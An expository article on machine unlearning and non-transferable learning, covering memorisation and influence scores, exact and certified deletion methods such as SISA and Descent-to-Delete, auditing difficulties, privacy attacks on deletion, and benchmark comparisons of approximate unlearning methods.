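# Machine unlearning and non-transferable learning: two ways to restrict what training data does to a model

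## How training data shapes a model, and why one would limit it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of particular training data, or of a whole body of knowledge, from a trained model. Non-transferable learning trains a model to work on one kind of data and fail on another. Most early work on unlearning came out of privacy law, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026). Non-transferable learning began with model owners who wanted to control how others used their models. Both are now part of efforts to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models, the systems behind chatbots.

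### Training and what it leaves behind

Most models in this field are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions built from simple connected units. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight or parameter, and together the weights determine how the model behaves. During training, a program sets the weights by feeding examples through the network, measuring how wrong the outputs are, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps a huge number of times.

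France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, explains in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) that training makes so many small adjustments to a neural network that the contribution of any one item is diffuse, and that methods for tracing it are still a research topic. Some older kinds of model, such as support vector machines, instead keep certain training examples explicitly among their parameters, so one can find those examples and remove them.

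A model is useful because it does more than reproduce its training examples. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish training, or finding weights that make few errors on a finite dataset, from learning, or making few errors on the wider population that the dataset came from. A model generalises when it also does well on new examples, and it has overfitted when its error on unseen examples rises while its training error keeps falling.

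A domain is a body of data with its own statistical character, such as photographs of animals, chest X-rays or English product reviews. A model's ability to generalise is limited, so it can be excellent in one domain and poor in another. Some of what it learns still carries over, because domains share structure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, notes that the early layers of an image model may learn to detect edges and basic shapes. X-rays contain edges too, so what a model learns from animal photographs can help it with X-rays. Non-transferable learning aims to limit this transfer.

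Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they train a network on billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Post-training then adapts the model, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check.

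Fine-tuning can be far cheaper than building a model from scratch. According to the same report, a leading system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, yet some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. A little fine-tuning can therefore steer how a model uses knowledge that took months to train in, and perhaps restore that knowledge after it has been removed.

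How a developer releases a model determines who can fine-tune it. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send requests through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and replace the model. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and change them. The developer cannot recall them, and safeguards are easier to remove.

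### Measuring what one example does

How much does a single example matter? Answering that takes a comparison between two training runs, one on the full dataset D and one on D without the example, with everything else the same. The memorisation score, which the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed, is the difference in how often the two resulting models give the example its recorded label. For example *i*, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ:

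> mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for f trained on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for f trained on D without i]

These are probabilities because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models.

Suppose a model gives an example its label with probability 0.9 when the example is in the training set and 0.2 when it is not. The score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the model's success on that example depends mostly on having trained on it. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a picture of a cat mislabelled "chair". No amount of other data would lead a model to that answer, so a model that gives it has memorised it. An ordinary, correctly labelled cat might have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93, for a score of only 0.02, because the model can learn the right label from the other cat pictures.

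The subtracted number matters as much as the score because it measures how well the model does on an example it wasn't trained on.

Cross-influence applies the same subtraction to a different question. It compares the two models on another example *j*:

> xinf(i → j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, for f trained on D] − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, for f trained on D without i]

Suppose adding one photograph of a rare dog breed to the training data raises a model's chance of correctly classifying a different photograph of that breed from 0.3 to 0.6. The first photograph's cross-influence on the second is the increase, 0.3.

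Measuring these quantities directly is infeasible for large datasets. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimates that it would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every example compared the models that included it with those that did not. This requires far fewer runs because the same models can be used for every example. For ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 models.

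About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Some were mislabelled or bizarre, but many were useful examples that were merely unusual. Removing all the memorised examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for a random group of the same size. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a single memorised training image noticeably changed the model's accuracy on a particular test image. Those pairs covered 1,462 test images, nearly 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended in this way on only one training image. Better engineering would not simply remove memorisation, because rare cases are hard to learn any other way. A method that erases memorised data should therefore be expected to reduce accuracy somewhat on similar examples.

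The score can be seriously misleading, however, for text that has near-duplicates in the training data. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique and 500 came in groups of five near-duplicates, whose answers differed from the original by a single word or word fragment. For language models, researchers measure influence by the drop in prediction error rather than by whether a label is right. The unique records had an average self-influence of 1.41, against 0.50 for the near-duplicates, so judging by the score alone, the model memorised the near-duplicates less.

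When Meeus and colleagues prompted the models with the questions, the models reproduced the answers far better for duplicated records than for unique ones. The overlap between the generated and true answers averaged 0.36 for the duplicated records and 0.07 for the unique ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If one copy is removed, the model still learns nearly the same text from the other four, so no single copy appears to matter.

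### Why deleting a record does not delete its effect

Work on unlearning divides the training data into the forget set, which contains the examples someone wants removed, and the retain set, which contains everything else. Deleting the forget set from a database does not change the model's weights, because they were computed with those records present and have not been recomputed. A record that had a score of 0.7 before deletion still has that score afterwards. Its cross-influence also remains, in the model's answers about other things, where people are unlikely to look for it.

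The obvious way to remove the forget set's effect is to train again from scratch on the retain set alone. How much this changes the model's behaviour depends on the two quantities above. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if the forget set has little influence on itself or on anything else, the new model will behave like the old one. It will still answer the deleted examples correctly because it learned how from similar examples in the retain set. If the forget set strongly influences itself and little else, like the mislabelled cat, the new model fails only on those examples. If both influences are strong, accuracy also falls on other examples.

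Somebody who asks for a record's deletion may well expect the model to know nothing about its contents afterwards, but a model honestly retrained without the record can still know nearly all of them. Conversely, training data can still influence a model that no longer appears to know it. In *Position*, a paper on the loose use of the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) imagine a model trained on worked mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. The developer then blocks the model from answering those particular questions. If the solutions taught the model a general skill at mathematics, it may still use that skill to solve other hard problems, and so still benefit from the unauthorised data.

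### Four reasons to want a limit

**Erasure rights.** Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data deleted on certain grounds. It is among the most frequently exercised rights under that law, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators. Whether the right covers trained models is disputed. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* reports that Hamburg's regulator took the view in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. On that view, the right would apply to the dataset but not to the model.

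The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that whether a given model is anonymous must be judged case by case. If a developer has processed data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the step is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. The opinion mentions unlearning only briefly, as one of several optional measures a developer might consider when people complain that a model regurgitates their data.

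The CNIL takes a more practical approach, asking developers who still hold the training data to consider retraining wherever that is not disproportionate. Developers may batch requests within a one-month deadline, which can be extended by two months for complexity. Retraining on this schedule is inconvenient for a small model and close to unworkable for one whose pretraining alone takes weeks or months. This difficulty is much of the reason researchers look for ways to delete data with less computation. In a later version of its guidance, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, the CNIL refers to "unprecedented difficulties" with models and asks for realistic solutions.

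There has been little enforcement so far. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT, on charges that included training without an established legal basis, poor transparency and failure to report a data breach. None of the charges concerned a failure to erase data from the model. In March 2026 the court in Rome annulled the fine because the Italian regulator should have handed the case to its Irish counterpart once OpenAI had a recognised establishment in Ireland, from February 2024 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Whether the training had a legal basis remains undecided. A commentary on the ruling, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), reports one fine in total and none still in force.

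**Copyright.** Writers and publishers object both to the use of their work in training and to models that can reproduce it. Yoon and colleagues list *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which book authors filed in 2023, among the disputes that drive interest in unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds lawsuits by newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The near-duplicate result matters here because a well-known text appears on the web in many copies and quotations, so a developer who removes only the file named in a complaint may change the model very little.

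**Unlicensed use.** A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has reason to control who runs it and for what. A licence alone is weak protection once other people have the weights. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers for noncommercial use, and within weeks someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. An owner facing this risk would want the model itself to perform well on the licensed task and badly on others, regardless of what the user has agreed to.

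**Dangerous knowledge.** According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Many safeguards either filter requests and answers or train the model to refuse. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can discard the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. Removing the knowledge from the weights, or making it hard to train back in, would offer protection that stays with the model after it is downloaded. Such a removal is harder to specify than the deletion of a record, because nobody can list every training example that contributes to an understanding of, say, virology.

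Unlearning restricts what a trained model keeps from particular data or about a particular subject. Non-transferable learning preserves a model's abilities in one domain while destroying them in another.

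## Deleting examples so that the model matches one retrained without them

Retraining a model from scratch without the forget set removes that set's influence. Research on example deletion therefore uses this retrained model, called the retrained reference, as its standard. Researchers look for ways to produce the same model with less computation, or to produce one that can't be distinguished from it.

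### What it means for two models to match

The phrase "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). Cao and Yang judged a deletion by its completeness and timeliness. Completeness is the share of test inputs on which the altered system and a retrained one give the same prediction. Timeliness is how much faster the deletion is than retraining.

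Cao and Yang's method suits algorithms that use the training data only through a few sums. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, needs little more than counts. If 400 of 1,000 malicious programs in the training data contain a certain feature, the classifier estimates its frequency as 0.4. To delete one of those 400 programs, the operator subtracts one from each count and computes 399/999. Retraining would give exactly the same number. They applied the method to Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, and cut the time for a deletion from over a day to under a second.

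Neural network training can't be reduced to a few fixed sums, because each step depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. For step-by-step algorithms, Cao and Yang resumed training from the existing model without the deleted example, and accepted the result if some retraining run could have produced the same model. This standard is weak for neural networks because training can produce a vast number of different models, and one that retraining would produce once in a billion runs would pass.

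Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, closed this gap by comparing probabilities instead of single models. Training is partly random, so a training procedure A applied to a dataset D yields a distribution over possible models. Let S be the forget set, D ∖ S the retain set and U a deletion procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every dataset and forget set,

> U(A(D), D, S) has the same distribution as A(D ∖ S)

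Two runs may still give different weights, but each possible outcome must have the same probability under unlearning as under retraining. Retraining meets this definition automatically, so its only difficulty is the amount of computation.

Ginart and colleagues sped up deletion for k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into clusters around computed centres. Their version rounds each centre to a point on a randomly shifted grid. A centre is an average over many examples, so deleting one rarely moves it far enough to change the rounded value. The program checks whether the rounded value has changed and retrains only if it has. Across six datasets, this and a second method made deletion over 100 times faster on average. Rounding works best when a model has few parameters compared with the size of its dataset, a condition most neural networks don't meet.

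### SISA: retraining only part of the system

For neural networks, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, changed how training happens in the first place, so that each example could influence only a small part of the system. They named the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into equal parts, or shards, with each example in exactly one shard.
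2. Split each shard into slices. Train a separate model for each shard, first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on. Before adding each slice, save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights.
3. To classify a new input, let every shard's model vote on the label and take the majority.
4. To delete an example, find its shard and slice, load the checkpoint from just before that slice entered training, and redo the rest of that shard's training without the example.

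The deletion is exact because the example was not used to train the other shards' models or the earlier checkpoints. However, "exact" here means matching a sharded system retrained without the example, not a single network trained on all the remaining data. If sharding lowers accuracy, it does so from the start, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

With 20 shards, a single request means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If the operator collects K random requests and handles them together, the expected number of shards to retrain, out of a total of s, is

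> s × (1 − (1 − 1/s)ᴷ)

For 20 shards and 20 requests this gives 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 13 shards, because some shards receive several requests and others none. The operator redoes about 64% of the training. With 60 requests the expected number is 19 shards, which is almost a full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues accordingly put the useful range at fewer than three requests per shard. Handling the 20 requests one at a time would take 20 shard retrainings, about as much computation as one full training run. An operator without shards would need 20 full runs to respond as promptly.

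Slices save less time. Deleting an example from the last slice requires little retraining, but deleting one from the first slice means redoing the whole shard's training. Even with a very large number of slices, a single deletion requires on average two thirds of the shard's training, so the speed-up is at most 1.5 times.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each. Deleting 8 examples from shopping records was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and deleting 18 from photographs of house numbers was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on both. On ImageNet, deleting 39 images was only 1.36 times faster, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the system's top five predictions) fell by 19.45 points. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with roughly 1,300 images each, so each shard's model is trained on only about 64 images per class.

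Starting from an already trained network recovers most of the accuracy lost to sharding. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a network trained on ImageNet to a smaller image collection, splitting only the smaller collection into 10 shards, top-5 accuracy fell by less than 1 point. But the ImageNet pictures can't then be deleted from the starting network without a lot of computation. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, since most of their data enters in pretraining. Yoon and colleagues describe exact unlearning as rarely attainable for large models.

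### Allowing a small, bounded difference

If an exact match costs too much, one can ask for a near match with a proven limit on the error. The usual way of stating the limit comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about individual records. A deletion procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset, every forget set and every set T of possible models,

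> Pr[U(A(D), D, S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ T] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. Otherwise e^ε limits how far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the ratio limit fails. A method with a proof of this bound provides certified unlearning.

Suppose someone builds a membership inference test, which inspects a model and guesses whether a certain person's record was once in its training data. On models retrained without the record, the test raises a false alarm 1% of the time. Let T be the set of models that set off the alarm. With ε = 0.1, the test can catch at most e^0.1 × 1% + δ of the models from which the operator deleted the record, or about 1.1% plus δ, which is barely better than an alarm that goes off at random. Because the definition covers every possible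 T, this limit applies to any test.

Larger values of ε protect much less. At ε = 1, a test with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most about 2.7% plus δ of deletions. At ε = 5, even with δ = 0, the two inequalities together allow the test to catch up to 99.3%, so a certificate with an ε this large gives almost no assurance to the person whose data was deleted.

The definition also doesn't require the resulting model to be accurate. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) allows the reference to be any procedure that sees only the retain set, not necessarily the original training method. Under this version, an operator could discard the model, release random weights and satisfy the definition perfectly, with ε = 0. A value of ε therefore means little without a measure of how well the resulting model works.

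### Certified removal from a linear model

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, worked out the bound for linear models, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. Training finds the weights w* that minimise

> L(w; D) = Σᵢ ℓ(wᵀxᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²

where ℓ measures the error on one example and n is the number of examples. The second term, known as regularisation, penalises large weights. It also ensures that the total loss has a single lowest point, where its gradient, or slope in every direction, is zero.

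Now remove the last example together with its share of the penalty. At w* the gradient of the remaining loss is no longer zero. It equals −Δ, where

> Δ = λw* + ∇ℓ(w*ᵀxₙ, yₙ)

The lowest point has therefore moved, and Newton's method estimates where it went. The method replaces the loss near w* with a quadratic bowl of the same slope and curvature, then jumps to the bottom of the bowl. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining loss, which describes its curvature, the jump is

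> w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

For least-squares regression the loss really is a quadratic bowl, so the jump lands exactly on the retrained weights. For logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, the curvature changes along the way and the jump misses slightly. Some gradient remains at w⁻, and its size is at most

> 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

Here C is an upper bound on the gradient of the error on any one example, and γ is an upper bound on how quickly the curvature changes. More data and stronger regularisation both reduce the gap between the updated model and one retrained without the deleted examples.

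Getting a model's weights close to those of a retrained model is not enough by itself to hide that a deleted example was used. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each training example affects one weight of its own, and that weight is exactly zero if the example was never there. If deletion leaves the weight at 0.0001, the weights are very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who inspects them can still tell that the example was in the training data.

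Noise hides what remains. During the original training, the operator adds a random term bᵀw to the loss, where b is a secret vector drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the leftover gradient after deletion is u, then w⁻ is the exact solution for a slightly different secret vector, b − u. An observer cannot tell the two cases apart reliably as long as b − u was almost as likely a draw as b. This holds when the noise is wide compared with the miss. If the leftover gradient is at most ε′ in size, the required width is

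> σ = cε′/ε, which gives δ = 1.5 × e^(−c²/2)

For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so at ε = 1 the noise must be about 4.4 times as wide as the largest possible miss. The misses add up over successive deletions, so the program keeps a running total and retrains from scratch once the total exceeds what the noise can hide.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained linear scene classifiers on features from a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Allowing more than 10,000 deletions before retraining reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for training. The certificate covers only the final linear layer, so it doesn't protect people whose Instagram pictures were used to train the underlying network.

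In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, oddly shaped digits were the hardest to delete, requiring much larger corrections than typical ones. This fits Feldman and Zhang's finding that models tend to memorise unusual examples.

A single Newton step also becomes less accurate when a model has about as many weights as examples. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies this case, with the number of weights, p, growing alongside the dataset. For a fixed number of deletions, the distance to the retrained weights shrinks only as 1/√p after one Newton step, but as 1/p^1.5 after two. The second step takes much less compute than retraining and greatly reduces the error that the noise has to mask.

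### Descent-to-Delete: correcting the model with ordinary training steps

Newton's method requires the matrix H, whose size grows with the square of the number of weights. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) avoids H by using gradient descent. After each deletion request, the operator runs a fixed number of gradient descent steps on the remaining data, starting from the current weights. The operator then adds Gaussian noise to a copy of the weights and publishes that copy.

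The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount m. It also assumes that the curvature never exceeds M, and that no example's gradient exceeds L. Two facts follow. Deleting one of n examples moves the lowest point by at most 2L/(mn), so the old weights are already close to the new target. And each step of gradient descent shrinks the distance to the target by at least the factor

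> γ = (M − m)/(M + m)

If M is three times m, for example, each step at least halves the distance, and five steps divide it by 32. Each deletion moves the target a little, and the steps that follow wipe out most of the accumulated error. Neel and colleagues show that after I steps per request, the distance never exceeds

> (4L/(mn)) × γᴵ/(1 − γᴵ)

With five steps and γ = ½, this is 1/31 of 4L/(mn). The limit does not grow with the number of deletions, so the operator never has to retrain from scratch, whereas Guo and colleagues' method requires retraining once the noise budget runs out.

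In the basic version, the operator secretly keeps the noiseless weights as the starting point for the next request and publishes a noisy copy. Only the published copy satisfies the guarantee, so somebody who stole the secret weights could learn about deleted records. Neel and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a stricter version that stores only the noisy weights. It needs more steps per request because each round has to recover from the noise of the previous one.

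### Certificates for deep networks

The argument that removing one example moves the target only slightly doesn't hold for deep networks. Their loss isn't convex and has many low points, so removing one example can send training to a different low point. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, most certified methods still assume convexity or a unique lowest point, and only a handful work without such an assumption.

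In model clipping, which Koloskova and colleagues published in 2025, the operator caps the overall size of the weights and adds noise while fine-tuning on the retain set. Any two models are then at most twice the cap apart, however they were trained, so enough noise can blur the difference between the original model and the retrained reference. This requires no assumption about the shape of the loss.

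Mu and Klabjan's rewind-to-delete, also from 2025, instead goes back to a checkpoint saved during training, continues training from there on the retain set, and adds noise at the end. This helps because two runs from the same starting weights, one with the forget set and one without, have had less time to diverge at an early checkpoint than at the end. The proof assumes that the loss has a gradient that changes smoothly and that every training step uses the whole dataset, whereas developers train deep networks on small random batches.

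Both methods rely on added noise for their certificates, and noise does more harm in a large model. Even in Neel and colleagues' convex setting, the bound on the excess error grows in proportion to the number of weights, and deep networks have millions or billions of them. Going back further or fine-tuning for longer permits less noise, but takes more computation, which reduces the advantage over retraining. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues attacked both methods on an image collection and on Shakespeare's text, they could not refute either guarantee, while popular methods without proofs did far worse. Koloskova is an author of both the audit and one of the methods that passed it. I expect such certificates to reach fine-tuned or modest-sized networks well before the pretraining of large language models.

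### What differential privacy already gives

Differential privacy limits each record's influence during training. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the inequality above holds between the models it produces from any two datasets that differ in one example. An operator who trains this way can meet a request to delete one example without changing the model, because training without that example would have been about as likely to produce the same model.

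A model can support exact deletion without being differentially private or otherwise protecting its training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training examples and labels new inputs by looking up similar ones. Removing an example from storage deletes it exactly, but does nothing to protect the examples that remain. Ginart and colleagues point out that even a system that published its whole dataset could support exact deletion.

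The free protection weakens as the forget set grows, because small influences add up. If one example can change the probabilities by a factor of e^ε, then k examples can change them by e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, and ignoring δ, a test with 1% false alarms catches at most 1.1% of cases when one example is deleted. That limit rises to 2.7% for ten examples, where the effective ε is 1, and to 99.3% for fifty, where it is 5. δ also grows, by a factor of about 1,400 for fifty examples. One person's photographs or messages can easily number more than fifty, so a guarantee for single examples may give that person very little protection. In certified unlearning, ε covers the whole forget set.

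An operator could make ε small enough to cover large forget sets, but the model would learn much less. Guo and colleagues trained a network on house-number photographs, using private training strong enough to cover ten deletions at a total ε of about 0.1, and it reached 22.7% accuracy. When they used private training only for the network's features and put a linear layer with certified removal on top, accuracy was 71.2%.

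### Can anyone check that a deletion took place?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that inspecting a model's final weights cannot prove that a record was deleted, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Each training step uses only the average gradient over a small batch of examples. A batch without the deleted record can have almost the same average gradient as a batch with it, so it can produce almost the same weights.

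A dishonest operator can fake the deletion of a record without changing the model. Suppose a regulator demands a training log that lists the batches and intermediate weights, and recomputes each step to check it. The operator finds every batch that contained the record, searches the remaining data for a substitute batch with a nearly identical average gradient, and writes the substitute into the log. The regulator has to tolerate small discrepancies because different chips round numbers differently, and the forged steps can fit within that tolerance. Thudi and colleagues showed that such forgeries are feasible for standard models and datasets.

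This is a serious problem for any definition that only requires the new weights to be close to weights that retraining could produce, but it does not invalidate the definition that compares distributions. An operator who does nothing still draws models from the distribution A(D), and if the record had a noticeable influence, that distribution differs from A(D ∖ S), even though a particular model could have come from either. However, the guarantee applies to the procedure, and a regulator who has only the weights cannot confirm that the operator followed it, because a single model is not enough to identify the distribution it came from.

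Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify only that an operator ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a mathematical proof that it ran a given program correctly. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that definitions based on retraining are generally not auditable, and replaces comparison with the unknown retrained model with a test of statistical independence that an auditor can run on outputs. A model that passes this test and meets a condition on its usefulness satisfies the usual definition of approximate unlearning. The auditor doesn't need to reconstruct the model's history, but the check is only as reliable as a finite sample of outputs allows.

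### Requests that depend on what the model has revealed

SISA's guarantee assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the models. In practice, they may request deletion because of something a model did, and their requests can then carry information about the model's hidden random choices.

An operator might split its training records at random into two shards, train a model on each, and publish both models. If people work out which model trained on their records, and everyone in shard 1 asks for deletion, the operator will end up with an empty shard. Retraining from scratch would instead split the remaining records at random, with about half in each shard. The empty shard is therefore strong evidence that it once held records that were deleted, even though the operator followed every step correctly.

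Gupta and colleagues show how to fix this in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). They choose the shards independently, so a record's place in one shard does not determine its place elsewhere. They also use differential privacy to limit how much the published outputs reveal about those choices, so requests that react to the outputs can exploit little of the hidden randomness. Descent-to-Delete avoids the problem more simply, because its bound on the distance to the best weights holds whatever the earlier requests were. Neel and colleagues state that their basic algorithms keep their guarantee when requests depend on past outputs.

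### Comparing the model before and after

Deleting a record can reveal it. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of 100 employees as 50,000. One employee asks for deletion, and the company correctly publishes the average of the other 99, which is 49,500. Anyone who saw both figures can compute the deleted salary as 100 × 50,000 − 99 × 49,500 = 99,500. Someone who saw only the second figure would learn nothing about the deleted record, and the definition of unlearning requires only that.

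Neel and colleagues cite an attack on SISA by Chen and colleagues that compares the models published before and after a deletion. Descent-to-Delete, Neel and colleagues' own method, adds fresh noise to both models, so the pair together is (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. With ε = 0.1, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a detection rate of at most about 1.2% plus 2δ, even when it uses both models. Guo and colleagues' method lacks this protection because it adds noise only during the original training, and its deletion step is deterministic. Descent-to-Delete's protection weakens as an observer collects more versions of the model, and it fails if the secret weights leak.

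People who never asked for deletion can lose privacy too. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider a user who requests a deletion and queries the model before and after it. When they removed 5% of an image collection from a network's training data, the network's predictions stayed fairly stable on the images it had kept, because it had memorised them. Its predictions on images it had never seen moved more. The attacker therefore measures the change in the model's confidence in the correct label:

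> change = confidence after deletion − confidence before deletion

The attacker trains similar models on other data to learn which changes are typical for training examples and which are typical for unseen ones, then checks which pattern a target image fits better. The attacker does not need access to the weights.

More faithful deletion would not remove this leak, since even two models that were actually retrained can show the same contrast. An operator can limit the leak by training with differential privacy, which reduces accuracy, or by preventing users from querying the old and new versions side by side. The second option doesn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloaded the old weights can keep them for comparison.

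## Testing deletion where there is no proof

Certified deletion is still impractical for most large networks because the certificates require too much noise or extra training. Developers instead use approximate methods, which adjust the trained weights in ways that plausibly remove the data's influence. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) points out that the ε and δ these methods achieve are generally unknown. Researchers therefore have to test by experiment whether the methods work, and many early experiments were too weak to determine this.

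### Four ways to approximate a deletion

The simplest method fine-tunes the existing model on the retain set alone. This is meant to weaken the forget set's influence through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from data they are no longer trained on. But a well-trained model already makes almost no errors on the retain set, so its gradients there are tiny and the weights barely move.

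Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, with each step changing the weights to increase the error on the forget set. The method has no built-in stopping point, and it also worsens the model's performance on other examples. A common fix, NegGrad+, performs gradient ascent on the forget set while training normally on the retain set.

Influence-function updates estimate where retraining would have taken the weights, using essentially the same Newton step as Guo and colleagues' certified removal. If the forget set is a fraction ρ of the training data, g is the gradient of its average error, and H is the matrix of second derivatives for the retain set, then

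> retrained weights − original weights ≈ (ρ/(1 − ρ)) × H⁻¹g

Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) use the formula in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* to show that gradient ascent generally moves a model's weights in the wrong direction. For example, suppose a model has two weights, g is 1 for each, and the retain set's error curves 100 times more sharply along the first weight than along the second. Retraining would move the first weight only a hundredth as far as the second, because moving it further would harm performance on the retain set, whereas gradient ascent would move both weights equally.

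Deep networks often violate the formula's assumptions, because retraining can end at a different low point of the loss and H may have no inverse.

SCRUB, which Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, treats the original model as a fixed teacher and trains a copy of it, the student, to agree with the teacher on the retain set and disagree on the forget set. Let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions on an example, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The student's training minimises

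> α × (average d on the retain set) + γ × (average error on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set)

where α and γ are adjustable weights. The two aims interfere with each other, so SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, and finishes with extra passes over the retain set to repair the damage.

SCRUB pushes the error on the forget set very high. This helps if the forgotten examples had wrong labels, but it harms privacy, because an unusually large error shows that somebody deleted the example. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore add a rewinding step. The program saves the student after every pass, then measures the final student's error on unseen examples of the same kind as the forget set. If that error is 12%, and the saved students had errors of 2%, 11% and 35% on the forget set, the program goes back to the one with 11%.

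*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) compared many such methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The forget set was half the images in one class.

| Model | Error on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 100.0% | 94.8% |
| Retrained reference | 9.5% | 100.0% | 93.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.0% | 100.0% | 94.3% |
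| Gradient ascent | 61.4% | 95.4% | 86.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 14.0% | 99.3% | 92.0% |
| SCRUB | 12.5% | 99.6% | 92.7% |

Fine-tuning left the model's answers on the forget set unchanged, while gradient ascent raised the error there far above the reference's. Influence-based methods were too computationally demanding for the full collection. On a reduced version with 1,000 training images, a one-step Newton update gave an error of 14.0% on the forget set, compared with 8.3% for the reference, and lowered test accuracy by about 3.6 points.

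### Comparing many models with many models

The retrained reference in the table classified more than 90% of the forgotten images correctly without having been trained on them. Wu and colleagues prove that when the forget set is a random sample, the retrained model's expected accuracy on it equals its accuracy on new data. This is because the retrained model depends only on the retain set, so the forgotten examples are new to it and come from the same population. A method that drives accuracy on a random forget set to zero has therefore moved the model away from the reference.

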